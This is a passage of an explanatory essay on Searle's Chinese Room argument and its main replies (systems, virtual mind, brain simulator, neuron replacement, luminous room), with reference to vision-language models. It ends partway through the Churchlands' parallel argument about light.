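# The Chinese Room argument and AI models that process images

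## What is the Chinese Room argument, and what does it claim to show?

The Chinese Room argument is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind that challenges the idea that a computer can understand something merely because it runs the right program. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined himself alone in a room, answering questions in Chinese, a language he did not know, by following rules for handling the characters. His answers would be as good as a native speaker's, but he would understand none of them. He argued that a computer running the same rules has nothing more than he has, so it understands nothing either.

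Searle (1932–2025) taught at the University of California, Berkeley. The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published his paper with more than two dozen commentaries, and philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued over it ever since. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, by 1991 the computer scientist Pat Hayes had defined cognitive science as the continuing effort to refute the argument.

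Searle wrote about programs that handle text. Vision-language models are neural networks that take images and text as input and produce text. They can often describe a photograph correctly, which raises the question of whether doing so means they understand what it shows. How far Searle's argument applies to this question depends on exactly what he claimed.

The basic idea behind the Chinese Room argument is older than computers. Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716) imagined enlarging a thinking machine until a visitor could walk into it like a mill, and argued that the visitor would find only parts pushing on one another and nothing to explain a perception. In 1948 Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a chess program in plain English that a person could carry out without knowing how to play chess.

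### Schank's programs and strong AI

Searle was responding to the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, who in the 1970s wrote programs meant to simulate the way people understand stories. People can answer questions about a story even when the answer appears nowhere in it. Searle gives the example of a man who orders a hamburger in a restaurant. It arrives burned to a crisp, and the man storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, any reader will answer no. If the man is instead very pleased with the hamburger and leaves a large tip, the reader will answer yes. Given the story and the question, Schank's programs could print the answer a person would give, because they held a "script", a stored representation of what people know about restaurants.

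Searle separated two views of what such a success amounts to. He had no objection to what he called weak AI, the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state hypotheses precisely and test them. What he called strong AI is the view that a computer with the right program literally understands the story, and that its program also explains how people understand stories. "Strong" describes the claim being made about the system, not how capable the system is. A person could accept strong AI for a very limited program, as Searle thought some people did for Schank's, or reject it for a program that outperforms every human being.

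Searle wrote in a note that he was not attributing strong AI to Schank. He took the view seriously because others had stated it without hedging. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, had written in 1963 that the kind of cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same as human cognition. Searle discussed Schank's programs because he knew them best, and he said the same argument would apply to any computer simulation of human mental life.

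### Inside the room

Searle tests a theory of mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked as the theory describes. So he imagines taking the computer's place as the operator, the person who carries out the program by hand. He knows no Chinese, and is not even confident that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese writing or meaningless squiggles.

People outside the room hand the operator a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which connect it to the first two and specify which characters he is to hand back in response to it. The rules refer to characters only by their shape, which is all Searle means by calling the procedure "formal". Unknown to the operator, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions.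 They call what he hands back answers, and they call the English rules the program.

If the story is the one about the burned hamburger, the operator will hand out characters that mean the man did not eat it. The operator does not know that any of the characters are about a hamburger, that some of them tell a story, or that anyone has asked him a question.

In Searle's scenario, the same people also give the operator stories in English and ask him about them in English, and he answers as any English speaker would. Searle then supposes that the programmers become so good at writing rules, and the operator so good at following them, that native speakers of Chinese cannot tell his Chinese answers from their own. From outside, the two sets of answers are equally good, but the operator produces the English ones because he knows what the words mean, and the Chinese ones by matching shapes.

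The argument depends on the English stories. Searle understands them and does not understand the Chinese ones, yet his answers are equally good in both languages, so the answers do not reveal whether he understands. The English stories also establish what Searle means by understanding, which is just his ordinary grasp of a story about a hamburger. The argument also challenges the Turing test. Turing proposed in 1950 that a computer should count as intelligent if people conversing with it in writing could not tell it from a human being. The room passes that test in Chinese, although Searle does not understand the language.

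Searle was more careful than his reputation suggests about the claim that the program explains human understanding. A defender of strong AI can say that a person who reads English also handles formal symbols, only many more of them. Searle admitted that he had not shown this to be false, but he said that it was incredible in light of the example and that nobody had given any reason to believe it.

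### The narrow argument

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy the core of the reasoning comes down to three lines, which run roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program, C, such that anyone or anything that runs C comes to understand Chinese by running it.
2. I could run C and still not understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold. The opening line only defines strong AI, and its important words are "anyone or anything". A program is an abstract procedure that many different materials can carry out. Searle mentions a computer that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had designed using a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. According to strong AI, the material makes no difference, so its defenders cannot object that the operator is a human, not a machine. A single case of C running without understanding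 is enough to refute strong AI.

The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that Searle could run C without understanding. Most people find it hard to deny that the man in the room knows no Chinese. It is less clear that this settles the matter, since a defender of strong AI might say that something other than the man understands. Schank himself was inconsistent about what understands. The title of one of his 1978 papers attributes understanding to the computer, while the text attributes it to the program. Critics have based several replies on the possibility that something else understands and on other points, and many of them accept that the man does not.

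### The wider argument

Why should the operator fail to learn Chinese, however long he works? Searle's explanation is that the rules give him the syntax of the symbols and leave out the semantics. Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them; semantics is what the symbols mean. In his 1984 book *Minds, Brains and Science* he turned this into a general argument, which in paraphrase runs:

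1. Programs are purely formal: they consist of syntax.
2. Human minds have contents: they have semantics.
3. Syntax is not the same thing as semantics and is not enough to produce it.
4. So running a program is not the same thing as having a mind and is not enough to produce one.

In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (*Scientific American*, 1990), Searle illustrated the premise about programs with Turing's early theory of computers. The symbols are 0s and 1s, and a typical rule is to print a 0, move one square to the left and erase a 1. A person can follow such a rule without knowing what the symbols stand for. Searle illustrated the premise about minds with a thought about the last presidential election. Words go through the thinker's mind, and they concern the election only because the thinker attaches meanings to them.

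The room supports the remaining premise, that syntax is not enough for semantics, because the operator has all the syntax a program could give him and no semantics. Searle also wrote in 1990 that this premise is at one level true by definition, and later in the same article he called it a logical truth. I think this second kind of support is weaker than he made it sound. Nobody disputes that the shape of a symbol is by definition not its meaning, but that doesn't settle whether a large enough system of formal operations could produce meaning. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, writing in the same issue, accused him of begging that question. To show that such a system could not produce meaning, he needs the room or some further argument.

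In one of Searle's examples, the operator gets bored and decides to treat the Chinese characters as moves in a game of chess. A third person looks in through the window and finds that she can read the same shuffling of symbols as predictions about the stock market. The operations are identical on every reading, so Searle concluded that nothing in them makes them about hamburgers rather than chess.

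If the wider argument is sound, it counts against functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of what it does in a system, whatever the system is made of. It counts especially against the version that treats thinking as a kind of computation, an assumption many cognitive scientists worked from in 1980.

### Original and derived intentionality

For the operator, the Chinese symbols lack what philosophers call intentionality, the property of being about something. The word has no special connection with intending to do things. Searle counts beliefs, desires and intentions as intentional states because each is directed at some object or state of affairs, but he excludes vague anxiety that is not about anything.

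Some critics said in 1980 that the operator's work was meaningful whether he knew it or not, because the characters in the room are real Chinese. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* reports that Searle answered by distinguishing two ways of being about something. A belief has original intentionality (he also called it intrinsic), which means it is about its object without anybody having to interpret it. A written sentence has derived intentionality, which it owes to the people who write and read it. The meaning of the characters in the room depends on the Chinese speakers outside. In the same way, he held, a computer's output is about hamburgers only for the people who programmed it or who read what it prints.

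Daniel Dennett, one of Searle's most persistent critics, rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality, arguing that all intentionality is derived. On his view, crediting a person with beliefs is a way to predict what that person will do, and it works for some machines too. If he is right, Searle's wider argument is much weaker, because there is no special kind of intentionality that the program lacks.

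### What Searle grants

Searle denied that anything thinks solely because it runs a program. He is often misread as saying that machines cannot think, but in 1980 he wrote that they obviously can, since human beings are machines of a kind. He added that an artificial machine with neurons sufficiently like ours could also think, and perhaps one built on different chemistry could too. He considered that an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work with something other than chlorophyll. In 1990 he again left open the possibility of a thinking machine made of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. He even accepted that a digital computer can think in a trivial sense, since the brain thinks and can itself be described as a computer running some program.

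Searle stipulates that the program works so well that native Chinese speakers cannot tell the operator's answers from their own. The argument is therefore not a prediction about what computers will be able to do. Progress in AI does not refute it, and a program's mistakes are not evidence for it.

Searle argued that if the program does not produce understanding in people, the causal powers of the brain must. He regarded intentionality as a biological phenomenon that depends on its particular biochemistry as much as milk production does. He saw no more reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to produce understanding than to expect a simulation of a rainstorm to make anyone wet. In 1990 he added the premise that brains cause minds, and inferred that any other system that causes minds must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's. He compared this to an electric engine,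 which may work quite differently from a petrol engine but needs at least as much power to drive a car as fast.

Searle never identified these causal powers. His best example is thirst. At least some kinds of thirst come from neurons firing in the hypothalamus, a small region of the brain, under the influence of a peptide called angiotensin II. In the same passage he conceded that scientists are largely ignorant of how brains produce mental states. The philosopher Margaret Boden objected in 1988 that what researchers do understand about the brain concerns the information its parts carry, not unspecified causal powers. That seems a fair complaint against Searle's positive theory, but it does not affect the wider argument, whose premises do not include the claim that brains cause minds.

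### Zero, and not a little

Several critics told Searle that understanding comes in degrees. He agreed, saying that he understood English well, French less well, German even less, and Chinese not at all. But he argued that a programmed computer understands nothing, just like his car and his adding machine. Its understanding, he wrote, is not just "partial or incomplete; it is zero." He considered it a metaphor to say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, because people extend their own purposes to the tools they own.

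Searle argues that a program supplies rules for handling shapes, and a better program supplies more or better rules of the same kind. If such rules contribute nothing to understanding, improving them does not produce any, and a computer that answers every question understands no more than one that answers a few questions about restaurants.

Still, the three lines of the narrow argument cannot support a claim as strong as "zero". If they succeed, they show that running C does not guarantee understanding. A particular computer running C might understand because of something else about it. Searle answered in 1980 that the computer has nothing more than he has in the room. In 1990 he considered whether a computer might give off consciousness as a by-product of its hardware, much as it gives off heat. He called this scientifically out of the question, but said that the Chinese Room argument was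 not meant to refute it.

Searle says in a note to the 1980 paper that understanding ordinarily implies both having the relevant mental states and those states being true or successful. He was concerned only with the first condition. A description's accuracy falls under the second, so on his terms a model could describe a picture without mistakes and have no mental states about it.

### From understanding to consciousness

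Searle's 1980 paper is about understanding and intentionality, but he later increasingly stated the argument in terms of consciousness. By 1992 he was writing that the mind consists entirely of conscious experiences, and in his 2010 summary of the argument he wrote that a program is not sufficient "for consciousness or intentionality". He linked the two by holding that a state with original intentionality must at least be capable of becoming conscious. David Chalmers, a philosopher who works on consciousness, concluded in 1996 that consciousness had become the real issue.

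The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the original argument does not directly support this shift. The operator knows from his own case that he does not understand Chinese, but the claim that understanding must be conscious is an additional thesis about what understanding is. People who reject that thesis can hold that a program might produce understanding without any experience, and that a robot might be roughly as conscious as a dog yet understand no language. For people who accept it, showing that a system understands a sentence or a picture requires showing that it is conscious.

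## Could the whole system understand even if the person inside does not?

The systems reply, as Searle called it, agrees that the man in the Chinese Room understands no Chinese but holds that the whole system does. The man is only one part of that system, which also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of Chinese characters. Searle associated the reply with Berkeley, his own university, and answered it first among the objections in his 1980 paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Ned Block, Daniel Dennett, Douglas Hofstadter and Jerry Fodor among the many people who have defended it.

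### The operator as a processor

Supporters of the reply compare the operator to a computer's processor, the chip that carries out a program's instructions. *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* (Block, 1995) describes the operator's work step by step. A blackboard on the wall shows a number, say 17. When a slip of paper with Chinese writing comes under the door, the operator takes down book 17 and looks up the squiggles. Following the book's instructions, he checks his scratch pad. Depending on what he finds there, he changes some marks on the pad, writes certain squiggles on a slip to push back out, and changes the number on the board to 193. A processor works the same way. It has a limited number of states, and its present state and input determine what it does next. The books correspond to the program and the pad to the computer's memory.

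Block argues that if computers ever think, it will be the whole system that thinks, not the processor inside it. Supporters of the systems reply therefore expect the operator to understand nothing, so his report of this is no evidence against the reply. Margaret Boden added in 1988 that the operator, unlike a processor, is a conscious agent. Readers imagine the scene from his position, which helps explain why they overlook the system as a whole.

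Some supporters of the systems reply claim more than they need to. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2002 that if a system appears able to understand Chinese, it must actually understand it. This is close to the Turing test's standard, which Searle rejects. Block also rejects that standard but still thinks Searle's argument fails.

### Searle's answers

Searle responded by imagining that the man memorises the rules and the Chinese characters, does all the calculations in his head, and works outdoors instead of in the room. The man still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that the system does not understand it either, because everything in the system is now inside him.

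Searle wrote that he was embarrassed to give even this answer, because the systems reply seemed to him so implausible. If a man does not understand Chinese, he could not see how the man together with some bits of paper might. But he expected people committed to strong AI to reply that the man who has memorised everything contains two subsystems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. Searle answered that the two are nothing alike. The English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants and that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" follows "squiggle squiggle". He regarded the Chinese subsystem as just the part of the English one that follows rules written in English for handling meaningless marks.

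In this comparison, Searle assumes that the Chinese subsystem knows no more about the Chinese symbols than the man does, which his opponents deny. The man certainly knows only that some squiggles follow others, but Searle gives no reason to think the same is true of the subsystem.

Searle also accused his opponents of begging the question. He asked what grounds anyone has for saying that something in the man understands Chinese, and could find only that the man's answers are as good as a native speaker's and that he has a program for producing them. Searle had offered the room as a case in which somebody has both and does not understand, so his opponents cannot simply point to them again. This is a good reply to anyone who asserts that the system understands, but it is less effective against a critic who says only that Searle has failed to show that it doesn't.

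Finally, he argued that the systems reply implies that minds are everywhere. If the right input and output with a program in between are enough for understanding, then his stomach, heart and liver would understand too, because at some level of description each of them processes information and runs any number of programs. An opponent might say that the room takes in information and the stomach takes in food. Searle answered that to the operator there is no information in either, and that observers could treat what enters and leaves the stomach as information if they liked. He connected this with a remark by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle thought that a theory with this consequence could not be a science of the mind, because it cannot distinguish minds from thermostats and livers.

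Searle's stomach example is a problem for supporters of the systems reply who count any input and output as enough for understanding. Most supporters require much more, a program that can keep up any conversation in Chinese. Stevan Harnad, a psychologist who defends Searle, noted this difference in *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (Hayes, Harnad and colleagues, 1992), an electronic debate among four researchers. He wrote that people could read the program's symbols as coherent letters from a pen pal, but could not read a stone or a thermostat that way. Harnad did not think this gives the program a mind, but supporters of the systems reply can use the distinction to exclude the stomach.

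### From the part to the whole

A critic can reject Searle's argument without claiming that the system understands anything. In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym* (1993), the philosopher Jack Copeland agrees with Searle that the systems reply begs the question, and he thinks that Schank's program did not understand stories. But he objects to Searle's inference from a premise about the man, that no amount of handling symbols enables him to understand Chinese, to a conclusion about the system he is part of. Copeland compares this to arguing that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea because Bill, its cleaner, has never sold any there.

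When the operator memorises everything, the system becomes part of the man, so the comparison with the cleaner no longer fits. Copeland accepts that this version of the argument is valid, provided that Searle adds two premises:

1. The system is part of the man.
2. If a person cannot do something, no part of that person can do it.

Copeland calls the latter premise the Part-Of principle. He says that Searle never defends it, and he offers a counterexample in which AI researchers imprint a program on a small area of a man's brain. The program proves theorems in tense logic, a formal logic for statements about the past and future. The man sees the formulas and proofs on a screen but has no idea what they mean. Part of him can therefore prove theorems that he can't prove himself.

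Searle could insist that the man can now prove theorems without knowing it. But then the man's honest denial would not be evidence that he can't, and the operator's denial would not be evidence that he doesn't understand Chinese. Searle's argument depends on accepting the operator's denial.

Copeland pointed out in 2002 that modules in the brain solve the tensor equations that enable us to catch cricket balls, so parts of people do compute things that the people themselves cannot. A defender of Searle might accept this counterexample but say that the principle still holds for understanding, since it would be odd to say that a module understands cricket. Copeland replies that Searle has said he finds nothing odd in the statement that his brain understands English, so he can't object to applying the word to a part of a person. Copeland also argues that if researchers could somehow make a man's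 liver work as a brain, with its own connections to the outside world, the counterexamples would extend to every kind of thinking. This should trouble Searle in particular, because he grants that anything with the causal powers of a brain can think, and a liver with those powers could understand Chinese while its owner understood none.

So the Part-Of principle is false as it stands. Searle needs a narrower principle, perhaps that when a person consciously does all the work of running a program, the work cannot produce any understanding he does not share. The cellar and liver examples do not refute this.

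### Two persons in one head

The Stanford Encyclopedia compares Searle's answer, in which the operator memorizes the books and does the scratch work in his head, with the later idea of the extended mind. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with memory loss who recalls things by writing them in a notebook. If an ability can survive a move from the head to a notebook, it should also survive a move from a notebook to the head. The operator still does not understand Chinese after memorizing the books, so it seems that the man, books and paper together did not understand it before.

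Block replies that memorising the components hides them but does not remove them. When the program says to copy something from one part of the memory to another, the man used to copy it between pieces of paper, and he now copies it between imagined ones. He still does the processor's job, and he now does the job of everything else in the room too. He is aware of following instructions and consulting his mental library. Block describes him as an English-speaking system that runs a Chinese-speaking one, and sees no reason why the English-speaking system should be aware of the Chinese-speaking system's thoughts.

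Block separates the two by imagining the work as a nine-to-five job. The program in his version describes the symbol processing of an actual Chinese speaker, and the man follows it during working hours. If someone speaks to him in English then, he asks them in Chinese to speak Chinese, or says a badly pronounced "No speak English" that the Chinese speaker once memorised. At five o'clock he stops, and reacts to Chinese like anyone else who knows only English.

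The man and the Chinese system he runs are not equals, because the system depends on him to operate. If he quits to become a magician, the system disappears. If the system decides to become a magician, its plans are suspended each day when he stops work at five. He can also resign rather than follow the program's instructions, for example if they would put him on a flight to China.

Block compares the man to people with multiple personalities, where one personality is often unaware of another. The philosopher David Cole, who had made a similar comparison in 1984, also held that the man who memorises the system does not become it. On this view, when the man honestly reports that he understands no Chinese, he is describing only one of two persons in his head. Searle would say there is only one person, but the man's report cannot prove that.

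In the debate with Harnad, the computer scientist Patrick Hayes denied that the memoriser runs the program at all. Loading an instruction puts a computer into a physical state that causes the next step, without the computer reading the instruction and deciding to obey it. A person who consciously works through the rules can get bored, take a nap or tell a questioner to shut up while he concentrates. Hayes compared him to a programmer who traces code with pencil and paper to find a mistake. If Hayes is right, the narrow argument's premise that Searle could run the program is false, so nothing follows from his failure to understand.

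Block and Harnad disagree about Searle's argument, but both rejected Hayes's objection that the man is not running the program. Block said that deciding to obey a set of rules is one way to become a mechanism that follows them, and that a man who says "shut up" is a defective implementation of the program. Harnad thought that anything that goes through the right states according to the right rules is running the program, whether or not it has thoughts about the work. Hayes admitted that his notion of an implementation was not yet exact. His objection would also rule out Turing's paper machine as a way of running a chess program, which seems a serious drawback.

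### The virtual mind reply

Anyone who says the system understands still has to say what the system is, and a man with a set of books is an odd candidate. Other critics propose instead that running the program creates a new mind that understands, distinct from both the operator and the whole collection of man, books and paper. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, suggested this in 1980, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, and it is now known as the virtual mind reply.

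The word "virtual" comes from computing. Programmers often write for a machine that exists only because another program makes an ordinary computer behave like it. These machines can run on one another in layers, with the physical computer at the bottom. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of video game characters. One console can run a clever character who speaks Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English, and neither character is the console.

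According to this reply, Searle has misstated what strong AI should claim. Defenders of strong AI can say that running the program creates an understanding of Chinese without having to say that the computer or the system is what understands. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued in 1989 that Searle had done nothing to rule out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities", meaning separate minds that exist in the same place at once. Maudlin was not defending strong AI, and his paper mainly attacked the idea that running a program is enough for consciousness.

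Chalmers and the philosopher John Haugeland explain the operator's ignorance in related ways. Chalmers calls him a "demon" who only makes the causal steps happen. In 1996 he suggested that the room might hold two mental systems in the same physical space, because the organisation that gives rise to the Chinese experiences differs from the one that gives rise to the operator's. Haugeland argues that Searle is asking what it would be like to consciously carry out the operations that are supposed to make up another mind, and that the answer is about the person carrying them out, not about the other mind.

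### One program, two people

Cole argued in the 1990s that the second mind could not be the operator's. He pointed out that Searle says very little about the conversation in the room. A program that could pass for a native speaker would have to answer not just questions about restaurants but also ones such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not express Searle's beliefs or draw on his memories, and his personality would not affect them, apart from his willingness to work hard. So if anyone means these answers, it must be someone other than Searle.

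Cole then supposes that a single program answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese answers show one set of memories, beliefs and desires, and the Korean answers show another. Asked in Chinese, the room says that it knows no Korean, and asked in Korean it says that it knows no Chinese. The program passes no information between its two halves. From outside, there seem to be two people in the room. Rapaport, in *Computer Processes and Virtual Persons* (1990), a set of comments on Cole's work by the computer scientist William Rapaport, lays out the reasoning about who these people could be. In slightly simplified form it goes:

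1. The person who answers in Chinese is not the person who answers in Korean.
2. The operator is the Chinese person if and only if he is the Korean person.
3. So he is both of them or neither.
4. He cannot be both, because then they would be the same person.
5. So he is neither.

The if-and-only-if step holds because the operator does the same job for both people, and nothing makes him one rather than the other. The same reasoning applies if a computer replaces the operator, so the Chinese person is not the machine either. Cole also argues that someone else could replace the operator while the Chinese conversation continued with the same person.

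Rapaport accepts that the steps are valid but thinks that "is" expresses the wrong relation. A machine implements a virtual person, and implementing something is different from being identical with it, so one operator can implement both people without making them the same. Rapaport also argues that in this case the operator does understand Chinese, but doesn't understand that he does. He compares the operator to a student who follows rules for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers without knowing what the rules are for. She is still computing greatest common divisors. The example works for computing but is less convincing for understanding. Searle's standard was his ordinary grasp of a story about a hamburger, and it is hard to see how someone could have that grasp without noticing.

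Rapaport also points out that the two people stay separate only while the program keeps their information apart. If they shared some information, such as visual information, the system would probably work out what was going on. The number of people there seem to be would then depend on how the program is organised, not on how many operators or computers run it.

Cole's argument shows that if anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is neither the operator nor the machine, but it does not show that anyone does. The apparent evidence that there are two people comes from the answers, and Searle denies that answers can be evidence of understanding. The comparison with video game characters does not help either, because the characters are distinct from the console but have no minds of their own.

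### Is there any reason to believe in a second mind?

Harnad thought his opponents had skipped this question. He argued that without strong independent reasons to believe the brain itself works by running a program, nothing justifies claiming that a computer or a memoriser produces a mind by running one. Until someone supplies those reasons, he thought, a "virtual mind" is only a set of symbols that people can interpret as if it had a mind. He used a simulated fire to make the same point Searle had made with a simulated rainstorm.

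He found the appeal to multiple personality especially weak. He said that condition is usually caused by things like childhood abuse, and that nobody has evidence that memorising rules for handling symbols can cause it. In 2002 the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose objected to the idea that a person's work could produce a "disembodied" understanding that has no effect on that person's own consciousness. He imagined a room the size of India, with Indians doing the processing, and thought it very implausible that their work would produce such an understanding.

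The computer scientist Donald Perlis replied to Harnad that because Searle claims to have refuted the theory that running the right program produces a mind, Searle's critics don't have to prove the theory. According to the theory, the mind arises at a higher level than the operator's work, so the operator should be expected not to find it. Perlis gave the example of a person who follows rules about patterns of pixels and unknowingly produces brilliant chess. He said that chess is being played, but not by that person. Harnad denied that any chess was being played, because chess needs a player and, in his view, there were only symbols that somebody else could read as chess.

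Harnad conceded that a second mind in the memoriser is logically possible, and he did not regard Searle's argument as a proof. He thought it showed that a plausible theory has an implausible consequence, and people reasonably use the same kind of reasoning to conclude that a stone does not understand Chinese. Perlis said that the supposedly implausible consequence just restates the theory, so anyone who rejects the theory on that basis already disbelieved it. Harnad is more convincing when he asks for evidence, but Perlis is more convincing when he says that the room provides none against the theory.

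Block accepts that the man who memorises the rules may run a separate intelligent system, but he suspects that this system may have no conscious experience, because consciousness may depend on how something carries out symbol processing and not on the processing itself. If Searle is right that original intentionality requires at least the capacity for consciousness, a second system without that capacity would understand nothing. But that conclusion would rest mainly on the claim about consciousness, and the man's ignorance of Chinese would add little.

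Nobody in this dispute has shown whether a second mind would exist in the room. The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. Searle and Harnad want a reason to believe in the second mind before they take it seriously, while their critics want a reason to exclude it before they give up strong AI. Intuitions about a case this strange may be unreliable, and that doubt applies to both sides.

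The dispute would be the same if the questions were in another language, or not in language at all. The operator identifies symbols by their shapes, so it makes no difference to his work whether they came from a story, a sound or a photograph. If the rules lead him to produce a correct description of a hamburger in a photograph, he will not know that there was a photograph. Searle could conclude that nobody in the room understood the picture, and a critic could reply, as before, that he had considered only the operator and not the whole system.

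## Does it matter whether the program is a rulebook or a neural network?

Schank and his colleagues wrote their programs' rules and scripts themselves. A vision-language model is a neural network, a large collection of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. A training procedure, rather than a person, adjusts those strengths until the network produces the right outputs. Several of Searle's critics agree with him that Schank's programs understood nothing, but they blame the kind of program and think that one organised more like a brain might do better.

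### The brain simulator and the water pipes

The earliest version of this idea is the brain simulator reply, which Searle had heard at Berkeley and MIT. Its supporters imagine a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a native Chinese speaker's brain while she understands a story and answers questions about it, but contains no information about restaurants. It could consist of many programs running at once, since the parts of a brain presumably work at the same time. Supporters ask what could differ between the computer and her brain at the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another, and argue that if the computer does not understand the story, it is hard to see why she does.

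Searle thought this an odd thing for a supporter of strong AI to say. He had supposed the whole idea was that researchers could learn how the mind works without knowing how the brain works, because the mind was a program that many kinds of hardware could run. But a supporter can consistently hold that the right program is a very detailed one.

Searle's main answer was to give the operator a different job. Instead of handling baskets of symbols, the operator now controls a set of water pipes with a valve for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese characters come in, he looks up in his English instructions which valves to open and close. After he has turned all the right ones, the Chinese answer comes out of the pipes. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He concluded that the program simulates the wrong things about the brain, because it copies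 the pattern of the firings but leaves out the brain's power to cause mental states.

The water-pipe case is weaker than the original room. In the room, Searle could judge for himself whether he understood Chinese, but nobody can check in that way whether the pipes do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the operator now only helps the system's causal processes along, so the verdict depends on an intuition that waterworks don't understand things, much like Leibniz's intuition about the mill. Kurzweil pointed out that the same intuition would count against human understanding, since a brain works by changing the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves.

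Searle also replied that the operator could learn the layout of the pipes and do all the "neuron firings" in his imagination. This makes the operator's ignorance relevant again, but the argument once more relies on the principle that no part of a person can do what the person cannot. Copeland's theorem-proving example is a counterexample to that principle.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

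Other critics imagined gradually replacing a real brain with an artificial one. In *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (1980) supposed that chips replace more and more of the cells in someone's brain, each responding to its inputs exactly as the old cell did. If Searle is right, the person would presumably go on talking as before but "eventually stop meaning anything by it", so that what listeners heard as words would be only noises to the speaker.

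Cole's version includes Searle. A man called Otto has a disease that disables his neurons one after another. Surgeons place a tiny artificial neuron beside the first one to fail. When its neighbours stimulate it, a light goes on in the Chinese Room. Searle then works valves and switches as his program directs, and a radio signal makes the artificial neuron release the same chemicals the old one would have. Neither man knows about the other. As the disease spreads, Searle takes over more neurons, and Otto goes on behaving as he always has.

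Searle has to say that Otto stops understanding English at some stage, and it is difficult to say when. Searle can't settle this by pointing out that he doesn't know what Otto is thinking, because nobody would expect him to learn that by running one of Otto's neurons, or a thousand. Searle's opponents have to accept something strange too. If Otto still understands English at the end, his understanding depends on a man in another building who is turning valves and has never heard of him.

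Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, examined the intermediate stages most closely. His subject is conscious experience, not understanding, but Searle linked the two. Chalmers starts with himself at a basketball game, seeing bright red and yellow uniforms, and ends with Robot, a system with silicon chips in place of all his neurons and exactly the same pattern of causes among its parts. Suppose that Robot experiences nothing. Then there are two possibilities for the stages between:

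1. Experience vanishes all at once, so that replacing a single neuron switches off everything the person sees and hears. Chalmers thinks this would be a jump unlike anything else in the laws of nature.
2. Experience fades gradually. Halfway along is someone he calls Joe, who sees a washed-out pink. Joe is as rational as anyone and his brain's organisation is unchanged, so he insists that the uniforms are bright red. He is wrong about nearly everything he experiences and has no way of finding out.

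Chalmers finds both possibilities much less plausible than a third, that experience never fades and Robot is conscious too. He does not claim to have proved this.

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle had already described three possible results of the replacement. The person's mental life might continue unchanged. It might continue while he loses all control of his body, so that doctors wrongly conclude he is brain-dead. Or it might shrink to nothing while his behaviour stays the same. In this last case, the patient is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice telling the doctors that he sees a red object. Searle thought all three were conceivable, though he found it "empirically absurd" to suppose that silicon could in fact duplicate everything neurons do.

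This patient, unlike Joe, knows what is happening to him. Chalmers replies that there is nowhere in the brain for this knowledge to be. The remaining neurons are doing what they did when the patient was enjoying the game, and Searle does not think the chips can have beliefs. So the patient would have to become horrified without any change in how his brain operates. This is a strong objection to the case as Searle describes it. But Chalmers assumes that beliefs must be reflected in how a system functions, and Searle could deny this, since he thinks mental states depend on what a system is made of as well as how it is organised. He would then have to explain how chips could produce a new belief that is not reflected in how they or the neurons function.

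Searle could instead deny that chips could do the work of neurons. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that this is compatible with Chalmers's principle, because the laws of nature might prevent anything except neurons and similar cells from having the organisation that consciousness requires. In that case, the Robot could not exist. But this defence is hard to combine with Searle's water pipes, which are supposed to reproduce a brain's organisation well enough to answer questions in Chinese.

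The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raises a different objection in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024). Someone with a partly silicon brain will say that his experience has not changed. But the people the argument is supposed to persuade doubt that silicon can support consciousness, so they have no reason to believe him. This is a fair warning against treating his word as evidence. Chalmers could answer that he relies less on what the person says than on how unlikely a rational person is to be so wrong about his own experience.

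If Chalmers is right, his conclusion also covers the Chinese Room. He imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people instead of chips. These people take over one another's tasks, keeping written records of what each part is doing, until one person does all the work with marks on paper. The organisation has not changed, so the system should still have experiences, though Chalmers does not expect the person to share them.

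### The luminous room

In January 1990 *Scientific American* published Searle's article together with one by the Churchlands. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, agree that the room does not understand Chinese, but they do not think it gives Searle the premise he needs, that syntax is not enough for semantics. They constructed a parallel argument against James Clerk Maxwell's proposal of 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. In paraphrase it runs:

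1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces are not the same thing as luminance and are not enough to produce it.
4. So electricity and magnetism are not the same thing as light and are not enough to produce it.

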